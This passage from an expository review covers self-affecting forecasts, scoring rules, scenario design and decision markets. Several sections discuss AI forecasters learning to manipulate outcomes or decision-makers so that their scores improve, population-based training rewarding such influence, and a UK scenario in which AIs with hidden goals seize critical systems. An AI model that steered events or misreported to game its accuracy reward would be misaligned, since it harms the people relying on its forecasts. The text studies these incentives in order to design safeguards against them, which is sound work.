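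Many economists responded to Lucas by building models in which people form expectations about policy, usually rational expectations, and act on them. In these models, the fall in unemployment disappears once people expect higher inflation, which corrects the mistake in the example. The models are less useful when people learn from the forecast itself. In the simplest versions, everyone already understands the economy and the policy, so they would learn nothing new from a published forecast.

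People seem to learn from official forecasts. *How do central bank projections and forward guidance influence private sector forecasts* finds that central banks' inflation projections appear to influence private forecasts of interest rates more than those of the economy. This suggests private forecasters read the projections partly for clues about what the bank will do next.

The label problem also remains when models include expectations. Central banks often project inflation and output on the assumption that interest rates will follow a given path. Galí's *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?* describes three ways to construct such a projection in models where people look ahead. All three assume the same interest rate path but give different projections for inflation and output. In these models, people's behaviour depends on the rule they think the bank is following, and several rules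 can produce the same path. Galí's result is theoretical, but it casts doubt on whether "the forecast if rates follow this path" has a definite meaning.

### Interest-rate paths and emissions scenarios

Central banks also differ over which interest-rate path to assume. The European Central Bank (ECB) described the main approaches in an April 2024 speech. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden published inflation forecasts based on the interest rates they thought would bring inflation to its target. The ECB and the Bank of England based theirs on the rates financial markets expected.

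Publishing a projection based on market expectations can change those expectations. Suppose a central bank with a 2 percent inflation target projects that inflation will be 3 percent if interest rates follow the path that markets expect. Traders can infer that the bank will probably raise rates above that path, so they revise their expectations. The projection may still be correct for the original path, but markets no longer expect the bank to follow it.

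A bank that uses its own interest rate path avoids this, but its projection will show inflation returning to 2 percent almost by construction. Readers learn more from the path itself, which, according to the ECB speech, gives guidance without formally committing the bank. With either approach, readers can't tell from a projection for one path what inflation would be if the bank chose another.

Climate scientists come closer to meeting the screening-off condition, at least for the physical part of their forecasts. Greenhouse gases warm the planet by the same amount whatever anyone has predicted, so a forecast can affect the temperature only by changing emissions. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven emissions scenarios for the next assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).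 In the "High" scenario governments roll back their climate policies, in "Medium" they freeze them as of 2025, and in "Very Low" they limit warming as much as is plausible. Across the seven, expected warming by 2100 ranges from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C above the late-nineteenth-century level.

The new scenarios also start from emissions, which governments can control more directly than the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In earlier rounds, scientists specified that amount and used climate models to work out the warming. In most of the new simulations, they will specify emissions and also use the models to work out how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. This may widen the range of results, but it comes closer to showing what would follow from a government's choices.

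Van Vuuren and colleagues note that many different scenarios could lead to similar emissions, so an emissions path doesn't identify a policy, and the economic story behind it is only illustrative. A carbon tax and a long recession might cut emissions equally and lead to the same warming but affect people's lives very differently. The scenarios also assume that climate change doesn't harm the economies producing the emissions, an assumption that matters most for the High scenario. A temperature forecast for a given path can therefore be reliable even when a forecast of incomes or food prices is not.

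### The UK government's AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI might develop by 2030, so that British officials can test their policies against them. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and AIs with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems. The other three fall in between and differ in factors such as how many workers lose their jobs and how easily people can access the best models.

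These scenarios describe different worlds and leave out any intervention by the UK government. They are almost the reverse of a conditional forecast, which compares policies. Officials have to work out for themselves what each of their options would do in each world, so a department with four options would need twenty forecasts. The scenarios provide only the background for these.

It is also hard to leave policy out completely. In the "Augmented Growth" scenario, allied countries agree on international safety standards for AI. If Britain is one of them, its government must have had some policy on the subject.

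### Whether leaving out probabilities avoids influence

Neither the climate scenarios nor the AI scenarios come with probabilities. The Government Office for Science says that assessing the likelihood of each AI scenario is outside the scope of its report, and stresses that the scenarios are not predictions. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that existing attempts to put probabilities on emissions rely on subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share.

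Forecasters have a good reason to leave out probabilities when their readers will decide what happens. A government that reads that emissions will probably stay high might give up on cutting them, or it might try harder. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider such reactions largely unpredictable. A forecaster who describes what would follow from each policy doesn't have to guess which one her readers will choose.

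However, readers may supply their own probabilities. In RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, puts its emissions at around the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without new climate policy, and says it was meant as a worst case. But many people presented it as "business as usual", the most likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. An explicit probability might have prevented the mistake, although the modellers would have had trouble agreeing on one.

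Scenarios can also contain judgements of likelihood without stating them as probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible. They designed the High scenario to have emissions "as high as plausible", and expect people to consider it less likely than the middle scenarios. The Government Office for Science lists as a key finding that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", which is an unconditional prediction.

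A larger objection is that the choice of scenarios can itself influence policy. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how this may have happened with the pathway RCP2.6. At a meeting in 2007, experts had to choose a low-emissions pathway for climate research. Only one modelling group had produced the lowest candidate. This pathway relied on growing vast amounts of crops for fuel and burying the carbon released by burning them, which nobody had tried at anything like that scale. The climate scientist Malte Meinshausen and others argued that leaving it out would itself be prescriptive, because policymakers would not consider the future it described.

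A committee checked the pathway's logic, and other modelling groups reproduced it, also by relying on buried carbon. The IPCC included the pathway in its set. It appeared to show that the world could still limit warming to 2°C, and in 2015 governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below that level. Beck and Mahony, who say that such pathways have "world-making" power, argue that this one also made removing carbon from the air a mainstream policy option, possibly at the expense of faster emissions cuts.

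Their account makes this influence plausible but doesn't show how large it was. European officials had already been asking for low-emissions pathways, so political demand may have led to both the pathway and the Paris target. But Meinshausen's argument is hard to answer, because leaving the pathway out could have influenced policy too. *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation* makes the related criticism that the IPCC's limited set of pathways has narrowed debate to futures that modellers consider technically feasible and cost-efficient.

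The UK government's AI scenarios were also selected from a larger set of possibilities. For the original 2023 set, researchers started with 32 combinations of assumptions and removed the implausible ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses broadly the same framework, with a new scenario to balance risks and opportunities. The Government Office for Science wants departments to treat the scenarios as a shared baseline. This would make their plans more consistent, but it could also leave every department unprepared for a future that the scenarios omit.

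Dessai and Hulme see promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. A forecaster can give probabilities for the outcomes under each scenario without saying how likely each scenario is. For the Medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues put median warming in 2100 at 2.8°C, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 3.7°C and about a 2 percent chance of 4°C or more. These figures reflect uncertainty about the climate and don't require a guess about what governments will do.

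Conditional probabilities are enough for someone who can choose the emissions path, but a city deciding how high to build a sea wall also needs to know how likely each path is, because it has almost no control over global emissions. The city could use this information without undermining the forecast, since its wall would barely affect which path the world follows. But if a forecaster publishes the path probabilities for the city, the governments whose decisions she is predicting can read them too.

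## Why rewarding accuracy can reward influence

When decision-makers can read a forecast of their own decisions, the forecaster can improve her record by understanding the outcome better or by making it easier to predict. If her pay depends on accuracy, she gains from both.

In the fuel example, the actual chance of a shortage after a forecast *p* is *q* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The forecaster's average penalty under squared error is the sum of two costs:

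(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting the chance. The second is the penalty for unpredictability, which even an honest forecaster receives unless the event is certain or impossible.

| Forecast | Actual chance | Cost of misreporting | Cost of unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

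If the forecaster announces that a shortage is certain, the exaggeration adds 0.04 to her penalty, but the penalty also falls by 0.08 because shortages have become more predictable. Her best-scoring forecast is therefore false, and it causes a third more shortages than the honest one.

She can also gain when people's reactions work against her forecast. Suppose the chance of a water shortage is 0.9 − 0.5*p* when she forecasts *p*. The honest forecast is again 60 percent, but 57.5 percent scores slightly better, by about 0.001. Residents who read the lower number save a little less water, and her score improves because this raises the chance of a shortage to 61.25 percent.

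The expected penalty from unpredictability is highest when the chance is 50 percent and falls to zero at 0 and 100 percent, so the forecaster gains by pushing the chance away from 50 percent in either direction, regardless of which outcome is better. If the honest forecast of a fuel shortage had been 40 percent, with motorists reacting just as strongly, she would have scored best by announcing 0 percent, which would have prevented some shortages.

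Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds the same pattern in a model where the chance of an event moves towards whatever an expert forecasts. Experts exaggerate chances above 50 percent and understate chances below it. Chan suggests auditing experts and fining those who misreport. Larger fines bring forecasts closer to the truth, but no fine makes experts fully honest as long as their pay also depends on a proper scoring rule. In the model, a flat fee combined with audits does produce honest forecasts. But an auditor has to find out what the expert believed, which is easier at a bank with internal documents than with someone who never wrote down her true estimate. A flat fee also gives the expert no reason to research the question.

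### Why honest forecasts almost never score best

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond squared error. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast earns the best score when forecasts have no influence. For every such rule, there are cases where the only fixed point doesn't score best. This can happen even when people react only weakly to the forecast.

A small lie adds little to a forecaster's expected penalty and removes much more by making the outcome more predictable. Suppose the forecaster in the fuel example raises her forecast from 60 to 61 percent. The actual chance rises to 60.5 percent, so her forecast is off by half a point. Squared, that error adds only 0.000025 to her expected penalty. The greater predictability lowers the penalty by about 0.001, roughly forty times as much.

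Under squared error, a fixed point between 0 and 100 percent can score best only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome, or if the fixed point is exactly 50 percent. Other scoring rules may have a neutral point other than 50 percent, but none has more than one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth response function were drawn at random, the chance of either condition being met at a fixed point would be zero.

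With squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual chance is at most the steepest slope of the response function times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. For the fuel shortage, the limit is 0.5 × 50 = 25 points, and the gap is 20. A forecaster therefore has little reason to misreport if her readers barely react to her forecasts.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes, and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them within their time limit. For each forecast, they squared the error for each outcome, added the squares and took the square root. The result averaged 0.10, about what a forecaster would get by overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter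 of cases. But the simulated forecasts probably had more influence than most real ones, since in a typical simulation a change in the forecast could move the outcome probabilities by more than half as much.

If there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as you like, provided you know a limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast probability. Suppose the response function has a slope of at most 0.5, and you want forecasts to be within one percentage point of the truth. Under a rule of this kind, the same mistake would be penalized about 150 times as heavily at 60 percent as at 50 percent. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near 67 percent and a few cents near 50, and an AI trained this way might learn little about events with roughly even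 odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule that guarantees a small error, the unevenness of the stakes grows at least exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, although possibly more slowly than under their own rules.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The best possible bound on the error shrinks only as people react less to the forecast. This rules out the repair for much of policy forecasting, since even a forecast of whether inflation will be below, on or above target has three outcomes.

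The repair also doesn't make a forecaster neutral when any one of several forecasts would come true if made, as in the bank run, because some would still score better than others.

### When a trained AI would have this incentive

Abram Demski's short story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic illustrates this worry informally. The machine's makers want it to be as accurate as possible, but its answers shape events, and it ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended. The narrator imagines Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever, because that would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) states that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one", which makes the same point more bluntly.

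*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* gives several examples of forecasts that changed events, such as a 2014 projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases that helped prompt the international response. But in its only example of a push towards predictability, governments made people adopt fixed surnames so that officials could tax and conscript them, not to improve a forecasting score. The case for worrying about AI therefore depends mainly on how developers train AI systems.

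Developers often train AI forecasters on questions whose answers are already known. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, describes a system rewarded based on the Brier score of its forecasts of past events. These forecasts can't change what has already happened, so the system gets no reward for influence. However, the model may already have seen the answers in its earlier training data, as Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

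*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training on open questions and rewarding the system once the outcomes are known. If people acted on forecasts made during such training, the forecasts could change the outcomes and so affect the reward. Whether the system would learn to use that influence depends on the training method.

Treutlein and Hudson compare two kinds of method. Suppose an AI forecasts fuel shortages and currently puts the chance of one at 60 percent. In ordinary gradient training, the developer adjusts the AI after each outcome in the direction that would have reduced its error. A shortage raises the forecast, and a month without one lowers it. At 60 percent these adjustments balance, so the forecast stays at the fixed point. The method ignores the forecast's part in causing the outcome.

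Now suppose the developer has the AI try different forecasts and reinforces those that score well. A forecast of 62 percent has an average penalty of 0.238, compared with 0.242 for a forecast of 58 percent, because each forecast changes how often shortages happen. Training therefore pushes the forecast up until it reaches 100 percent. The developer didn't ask for more shortages, and this can happen even if the AI doesn't understand that it is causing them.

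Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, doesn't always reward influence. *FutureWorld* scores several answers to the same question against the same outcome and compares them. If one answer had made that outcome more predictable, it would have raised the other answers' scores too, so the system should have little incentive to influence outcomes.

Treutlein and Hudson list other processes that lead to honest forecasts. One is repeated retraining, when it converges. Another is a prediction market in which every trader is small, because no single trader can gain much by moving the price to influence the event. They don't consider fixed points safe in general, since an accurate forecast can bring about a terrible outcome. But the fixed point the AI reaches would depend on where training started rather than on which one is easiest to predict.

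Training on past data isn't a complete safeguard either. An AI might learn to consider possible answers, predict what would follow from each, and choose the one with the best expected score. On past questions this gives the same result as honest forecasting, but once people act on the answers, the AI's choice of answer also influences what happens. Hudson also warns that an AI could behave differently once it knows it can affect the outcome, even if it never had that chance in training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model that is optimising only its current forecast would still have an incentive to favour outcomes that become nearly certain once announced. The paper presents this as a plausible danger, without assuming that models generally try to maximise their accuracy.

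Selection between models can create the same incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a task in which a program had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for the current round was always zero for both. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round.

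Ordinary gradient training led to honest predictions. Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of accuracy stayed the same, but many of the programs began to make the false prediction, because copies that had made their own future easier to predict were more likely to survive.

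The team could prevent this in the simple task by moving the programs between environments, so a program that made one environment more predictable would leave before it could benefit. Moving the programs didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of a service recommending news to users. The experiments show that selection can reward influence, but the researchers had designed each environment with an easy way to exert it. A ministry that tried a few forecasting models and kept the one with the best record would be selecting in a similar way, but over far fewer rounds.

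*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the incentive to influence outcomes from the whole development process. The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset. The consequences of its published forecasts would never affect its training, and developers couldn't use them to choose between versions of it. The paper argues that a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, that predictors making such errors are rare among all possible ones, and that training without feedback from consequences would not favor them.

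This argument is theoretical and depends partly on a method for separating facts from what people merely claim, which the paper specifies but doesn't build. The approach would also stop an organisation from replacing a forecaster because its published forecasts had turned out badly, even though most organisations would expect to judge a forecaster that way.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

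*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) offers a different solution for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Its "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

The user asks a question whose answer a computer will later be able to check, such as what a company's profit will be next year. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw determines whether the user sees it. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and the user then reads the answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

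The oracle's reward is

*I* × *S*(*f*, *y*),

where *S* is the score for forecast *f* and outcome *y*, and *I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. When *I* is 1, nobody has seen the forecast, so it can't have affected the outcome. When *I* is 0, the forecast may affect the outcome but the oracle earns nothing from it. The assumption behind proper scoring rules therefore holds again, and the oracle does best by reporting the outcome it expects when nobody reads its answer.

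The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. Without a forecast, the chance of a fuel shortage would be 50 percent and the chance of a water shortage 70 percent. The oracle would report those numbers, but once people had read them, both chances would be 55 percent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same effect in an experiment with 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit. If investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. The oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if nobody saw its forecasts, but the forecasts it published stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, it forecast 6 and the company earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

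Whether a forecast should account for its own effect depends on what the reader needs to know. An official deciding whether to warn residents about a water shortage needs to know the risk if nobody warns them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want self-defeating predictions. But an official deciding how many water tankers to hire after the warning needs to know the risk once people have heard it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that a counterfactual forecast "describes the wrong world" for someone who has read it and may act on it.

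The design also has practical problems for policy. During an erasure, officials go without a forecast they may badly need, and they can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then have to predict the effect of the second one's answer. The oracle also learns only from erasures. If a central bank used one for its quarterly forecast and erased 1 percent of the answers, it would get one usable result every 25 years on average. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the AI's model of the world. Nobody has to go without a forecast, but the answer's accuracy then depends on how well the model represents people's behavior without one.

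Heitzig would rather have the oracle take its readers' reactions into account, but he worries that an oracle able to choose between several self-consistent answers could learn to pick the one that leads to the outcome it favours. He proposes that it instead report a range determined by a fixed rule. In simple cases, one end of the range is the chance of the event if the oracle gives no answer. The other end is the fixed point reached by starting from that chance and repeatedly revising it to account for readers' reactions. If the chance of a bank run were 25 percent without a forecast, the oracle in the earlier example would report 10 to 25 percent.

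This takes the choice away from the oracle, but someone still has to choose the rule. Heitzig describes another rule that would include every fixed point. For the bank run, it would give a range of at least 10 to 90 percent, which wouldn't help depositors much. The simple version also assumes that people react to a range no more strongly than they would to some number within it, but depositors who dislike uncertainty might react more strongly to the range.

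### Biased forecasts from competent forecasters

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy, and not about the outcome itself, can still have an incentive to misreport. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) shows this for forecasters who are unsure how a policy-maker will react to their forecasts.

Suppose inflation will be 6 percent if the central bank does nothing, and its target is 2 percent. The bank's economist thinks the bank is equally likely to ignore her forecast or to cut inflation by one point for every point the forecast is above the target. If she forecasts 4.67 percent, inflation will be either 6 or 3.33 percent. The average is 4.67, so her forecast is unbiased, and her average squared error is 1.78.

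If she forecasts 4.4 percent instead, inflation will be either 6 or 3.6 percent, with an average of 4.8. Her forecast is now too low on average, but her average squared error falls to 1.60, the lowest she can achieve. If the bank reacts, it reacts less to the lower forecast. As in the fuel example, she accepts some error in return for a more predictable outcome.

If the forecaster knew exactly how the bank would react, she could allow for it and her best forecast would be unbiased. Without that knowledge, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show, her best forecast is generally biased, even if the bank understands her reasoning and can work backwards from her forecast to what would happen without a policy change.

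They think this may help explain a puzzle about the US Federal Reserve. Its staff's inflation forecasts were too high on average for some long periods and too low for others. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, when the staff forecast one percentage point more inflation, inflation tended to be about one point higher. By the mid-2000s this relationship had turned negative, and towards the end of the data in 2016 there was no clear relationship. Economists have usually attributed such patterns to irrational forecasting or to a preference for erring on one side. In the model, a competent forecaster with neither fault could produce the same patterns, because the direction of her bias depends on whether inflation is heading above or below the target.

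Bias alone therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is incompetent. But Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu didn't measure how uncertain the Federal Reserve's staff were about the reaction of the officials who set interest rates, so they haven't shown that the staff's forecasts were the best possible. Many economists also think the staff's forecasts assumed a path for interest rates, in which case the staff weren't trying to predict the officials' reaction. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu reply that the staff chose the path with economic conditions in mind and used judgement to adjust the final numbers. Their model implies that the bias should be smaller when the officials' reactions are easier to predict, and evidence of this would make their explanation more convincing.

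## Honest forecasts for options that are not chosen

Officials can check a conditional forecast only for the policy they adopt, so a forecaster who is paid for accuracy can gain by talking them out of a policy whose results are hard to predict.

Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells. A minister will adopt whichever of two policies has the better forecast. The first has a 50 percent chance of success and the second has a 25 percent chance. The forecaster knows this, and her pay depends on the log score, a proper scoring rule equal to the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The score is zero if she gave it a probability of 100 percent, and the lower the probability she gave, the more negative the score.

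If she is honest, the minister adopts the first policy and her expected score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If she gives the first policy only a 20 percent chance and tells the truth about the second, the minister adopts the second and her expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The lie halves the chance of success, but it raises her score because the second policy's result is easier to predict. Her record also looks perfect, because the second policy succeeds 25 percent of the time, as she said it would, and nobody tests her forecast for the first. Boeken and colleagues show that squared error creates the same incentive, since the lie cuts her expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.19.

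The incentive is harmless when the best policy is also the most predictable, for example if the chances of success are 90 and 60 percent. It can be very harmful when the worst policy is the most predictable. In another of Hudson's examples, a hospital decides whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90 percent chance of dying without it and a 20 percent chance with it. Death without the care is easier to predict than survival with it. The forecaster scores best by correctly forecasting a 90 percent risk of death without the care and falsely forecasting an even higher risk with it, so that the hospital withholds the care.

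Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can rule out this kind of manipulation if there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, whichever one the decision-maker wants. Of the four main remedies, three each drop one of the proof's three conditions, and the fourth scores a forecast against several results instead of one.

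### Choosing at random

The minister could give every policy some chance of adoption. Chen, Kash and colleagues propose a method for this in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). The minister reads the forecasts, draws a policy at random and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of drawing that policy. The draw can strongly favour the policy that looks best.

If a policy has a 10 percent chance of adoption, its forecast counts ten times as much when the policy is adopted. Each forecast therefore has an average weight of one, and the forecaster gains nothing by changing a policy's chance of adoption. In the example, forecasting a 20 percent chance of success for the first policy now lowers her expected score by 0.22, however the minister reacts.

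Chen and colleagues also prove that a forecaster has a positive reason to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about a policy that has no chance of adoption, any given report would earn them the same expected score, so no payment rule can make honesty the single best choice for both.

The drawback is that the minister will sometimes adopt a policy that looks worse. Making this rarer increases the maximum possible payment. If a policy has a one in a thousand chance of adoption, the score for its forecast is multiplied by a thousand when the policy is adopted. The most the minister might have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

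The forecaster also has to believe that the minister will abide by the draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, and they call this "simply not credible behavior". A ministry could use the method where it already runs randomised trials, such as those that assign job-training schemes to towns by lot. But a cabinet is unlikely to draw lots over a lockdown. Even if it promised to, it might refuse to carry out a policy it considered disastrous, and a forecaster who expected this would again have an incentive to forecast dishonestly.

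### Paying for good results

The decision-maker can instead ask an expert which policy to adopt and follow the advice. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that an expert can have an incentive to recommend the best policy even if the decision-maker never chooses at random. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) works out what form the payments must take. The expert receives or buys shares in the project, and each share pays more the better things turn out for the decision-maker. This drops the symmetry condition, because the payment depends on which outcomes the decision-maker wants.

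A fixed number of shares gives the expert a reason to recommend the best policy but no reason to say how good it is. Selling shares at rising prices gives her a reason to do both. Suppose each share pays $1 if the recommended policy succeeds, and the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on. An expert who recommends a policy with a 50 percent chance of success will buy 50 shares, because each further share costs more than its expected payout. Her expected profit is $12.25. If she recommended the other policy, which has a 25 percent chance of success, she would buy 25 shares and expect to make $3. She therefore recommends the better policy, and the number of shares she buys reveals its chance of success.

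Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment rule always encourages an expert to make the best recommendation, the only forecast it can reward is how good the outcome will be on average. A minister who also wanted to know the risk of a very bad result couldn't pay for an accurate answer, because the payment would tempt the expert to recommend an option with a more predictable outcome.

Boeken and colleagues get around this limit by assuming that the minister knows a minimum amount by which the best policy is better than any other. A bonus for accuracy that is always smaller than this amount will not tempt the expert to recommend a worse policy, but it gives her a reason to forecast every outcome of the recommended policy honestly. They suggest that the assumption may hold for a bold yes-or-no decision, such as whether to perform a risky operation. It is less realistic for a budget with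 hundreds of possible versions, many of them almost equally good.

Governments would find it hard to say what a share should pay. Hudson objects that the method requires decision-makers to specify their values, and that it can fail if the outcome changes those values or their ability to report them. A government could judge the results afterwards instead of specifying its values in advance. But then the expert would have a stake in the government's verdict as well as in the policy, and might prefer policies whose failures are hard to see.

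Using several experts brings further restrictions. Experts must not profit if the project fails, so the government can't let them bet against it and would have to stop them from doing so elsewhere, for example by selling shares in companies that the project would help. The government also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does, so an expert whose information turns out to be useless may still earn money.

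### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters, while keeping a symmetric scoring rule and letting the minister always choose the policy that looks best. With two, each forecaster's pay is her own score minus the other's. If the minister adopts a more predictable policy, both scores rise equally and neither forecaster gains.

The minister also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In the main version, the minister believes the more favourable forecast for each policy and then adopts the policy that looks best. We can see why this leads to the right choice by looking at the two ways both forecasters might mislead the minister.

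The two forecasters might both give the first policy a 20 percent chance of success when its true chance is 50 percent. If one of them reported 50 percent instead, the minister would adopt the policy, and that forecaster would expect to outscore her rival by 0.22. Or they might both give the second policy a 60 percent chance when its true chance is 25 percent. If one of them reported 25 percent instead, the minister would still adopt the policy because of the other's forecast, and the honest forecaster would expect to outscore her rival by about 0.25. In both cases, either forecaster can gain by telling the truth, so they have no stable way of misleading the minister into the wrong choice.

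Forecasts for rejected policies can still be somewhat inaccurate, since nobody tests them. A minister who wants those forecasts to be honest too can choose at random among only the policies that would be acceptable anyway. This is an advantage over Chen and colleagues' method, which requires some chance of adopting even a disastrous policy.

Hudson also shows how to compare a large number of options. The minister splits them in half, asks for a forecast for each half, keeps the better half and repeats. Ten rounds are enough to find the best of 1,024 versions of a plan.

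To test the method, Hudson trained small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the decision. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. When the networks competed under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results continued to improve.

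A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. These results support the theory, but they come from an invented world with random preferences and no real data.

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows more than her rival can gain by steering the minister towards the policy where her advantage is largest. Suppose both know that the first policy has a 50 percent chance of success. One also knows that the second has a 45 percent chance, while her rival believes it has a 20 percent chance. If both are honest, the minister adopts the first policy and they tie. If the better-informed forecaster claims 51 percent for the second policy, the minister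 adopts it, and she wins easily because 51 is much closer than 20 to the true figure of 45.

A government could pay each of two teams a flat fee plus or minus the difference in their scores. But the teams might share the same errors, especially if they used the same data or the same AI model. If both wrongly believed that the first policy had a 20 percent chance, both would report that figure and the minister would see no disagreement. Competition gives each team a reason to look for the other's mistakes, but only where correcting them could affect which policy the minister adopts.

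The teams can't earn more from the government by colluding, because one team's gain is the other's loss. But they also lose nothing if both stick to the agreement, so a small bribe from an interested company might be enough to make them collude. The temptation to betray the agreement offers some protection against this. With three or more forecasters, cooperation can even help. If the minister averages their forecasts, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest, but Hudson proves that the minister will still choose the right policy if groups of forecasters can cooperate to exploit a lie.

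### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the forecaster only for misreporting, not for the unpredictability that gives her a reason to steer the minister's choice. This requires an estimate of the outcome's true probability, which the minister can get by observing several results of the same policy.

If *n* towns adopt a policy and it succeeds in a fraction *s* of them, the penalty for a forecast *f* is

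(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the share of towns where the policy succeeds. Part of this gap is due to luck, because even a perfect forecast will rarely match the share in a handful of towns. The second term subtracts the amount that luck adds on average. For example, if the forecast is 50 percent and the policy succeeds in three towns out of four, both terms are 0.0625 and the penalty is zero. Any one penalty may be far from the forecaster's true error, but it is right on average, even with only two towns.

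An honest forecaster now expects a penalty of zero whichever policy the minister adopts, so she has nothing to gain by steering the minister's choice. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require the minister to know how likely each policy was to be adopted. It also works when the public reacts to the forecast directly, if an accurate forecast exists. In the fuel example, the forecaster would do best by announcing the true 60 percent.

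However, she can still lie about a rejected policy without penalty. If she gives a falsely pessimistic forecast for the first policy and an honest one for the second, the minister adopts the second and her expected penalty is again zero. Under this method she gains nothing by lying, but she is penalized for it only if some towns try each policy.

A school or hospital system could use this kind of scoring, because many sites adopt the same policy at once. The scoring wouldn't work for a national lockdown, which produces a single result. The results also have to be independent of one another. If a recession hit every town in the same year, the formula would count much of their shared bad luck as the forecaster's error.

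### Decision markets

A decision market uses traders instead of appointed forecasters. The organiser opens one market for each option, adopts the option with the best price and cancels all trades in the other markets. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson recalls proposing such markets in 1999 and soon naming their use in government "futarchy". Under futarchy, voters would decide what outcomes they want, and the government would use the markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them.

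Cancelling trades creates the same incentive to understate an option's chances. In an example from Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper, a company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader knows the chance for solar is really one-third and agrees with the market about wind. The market pays her for improving on the previous forecast, as measured by a version of squared error.

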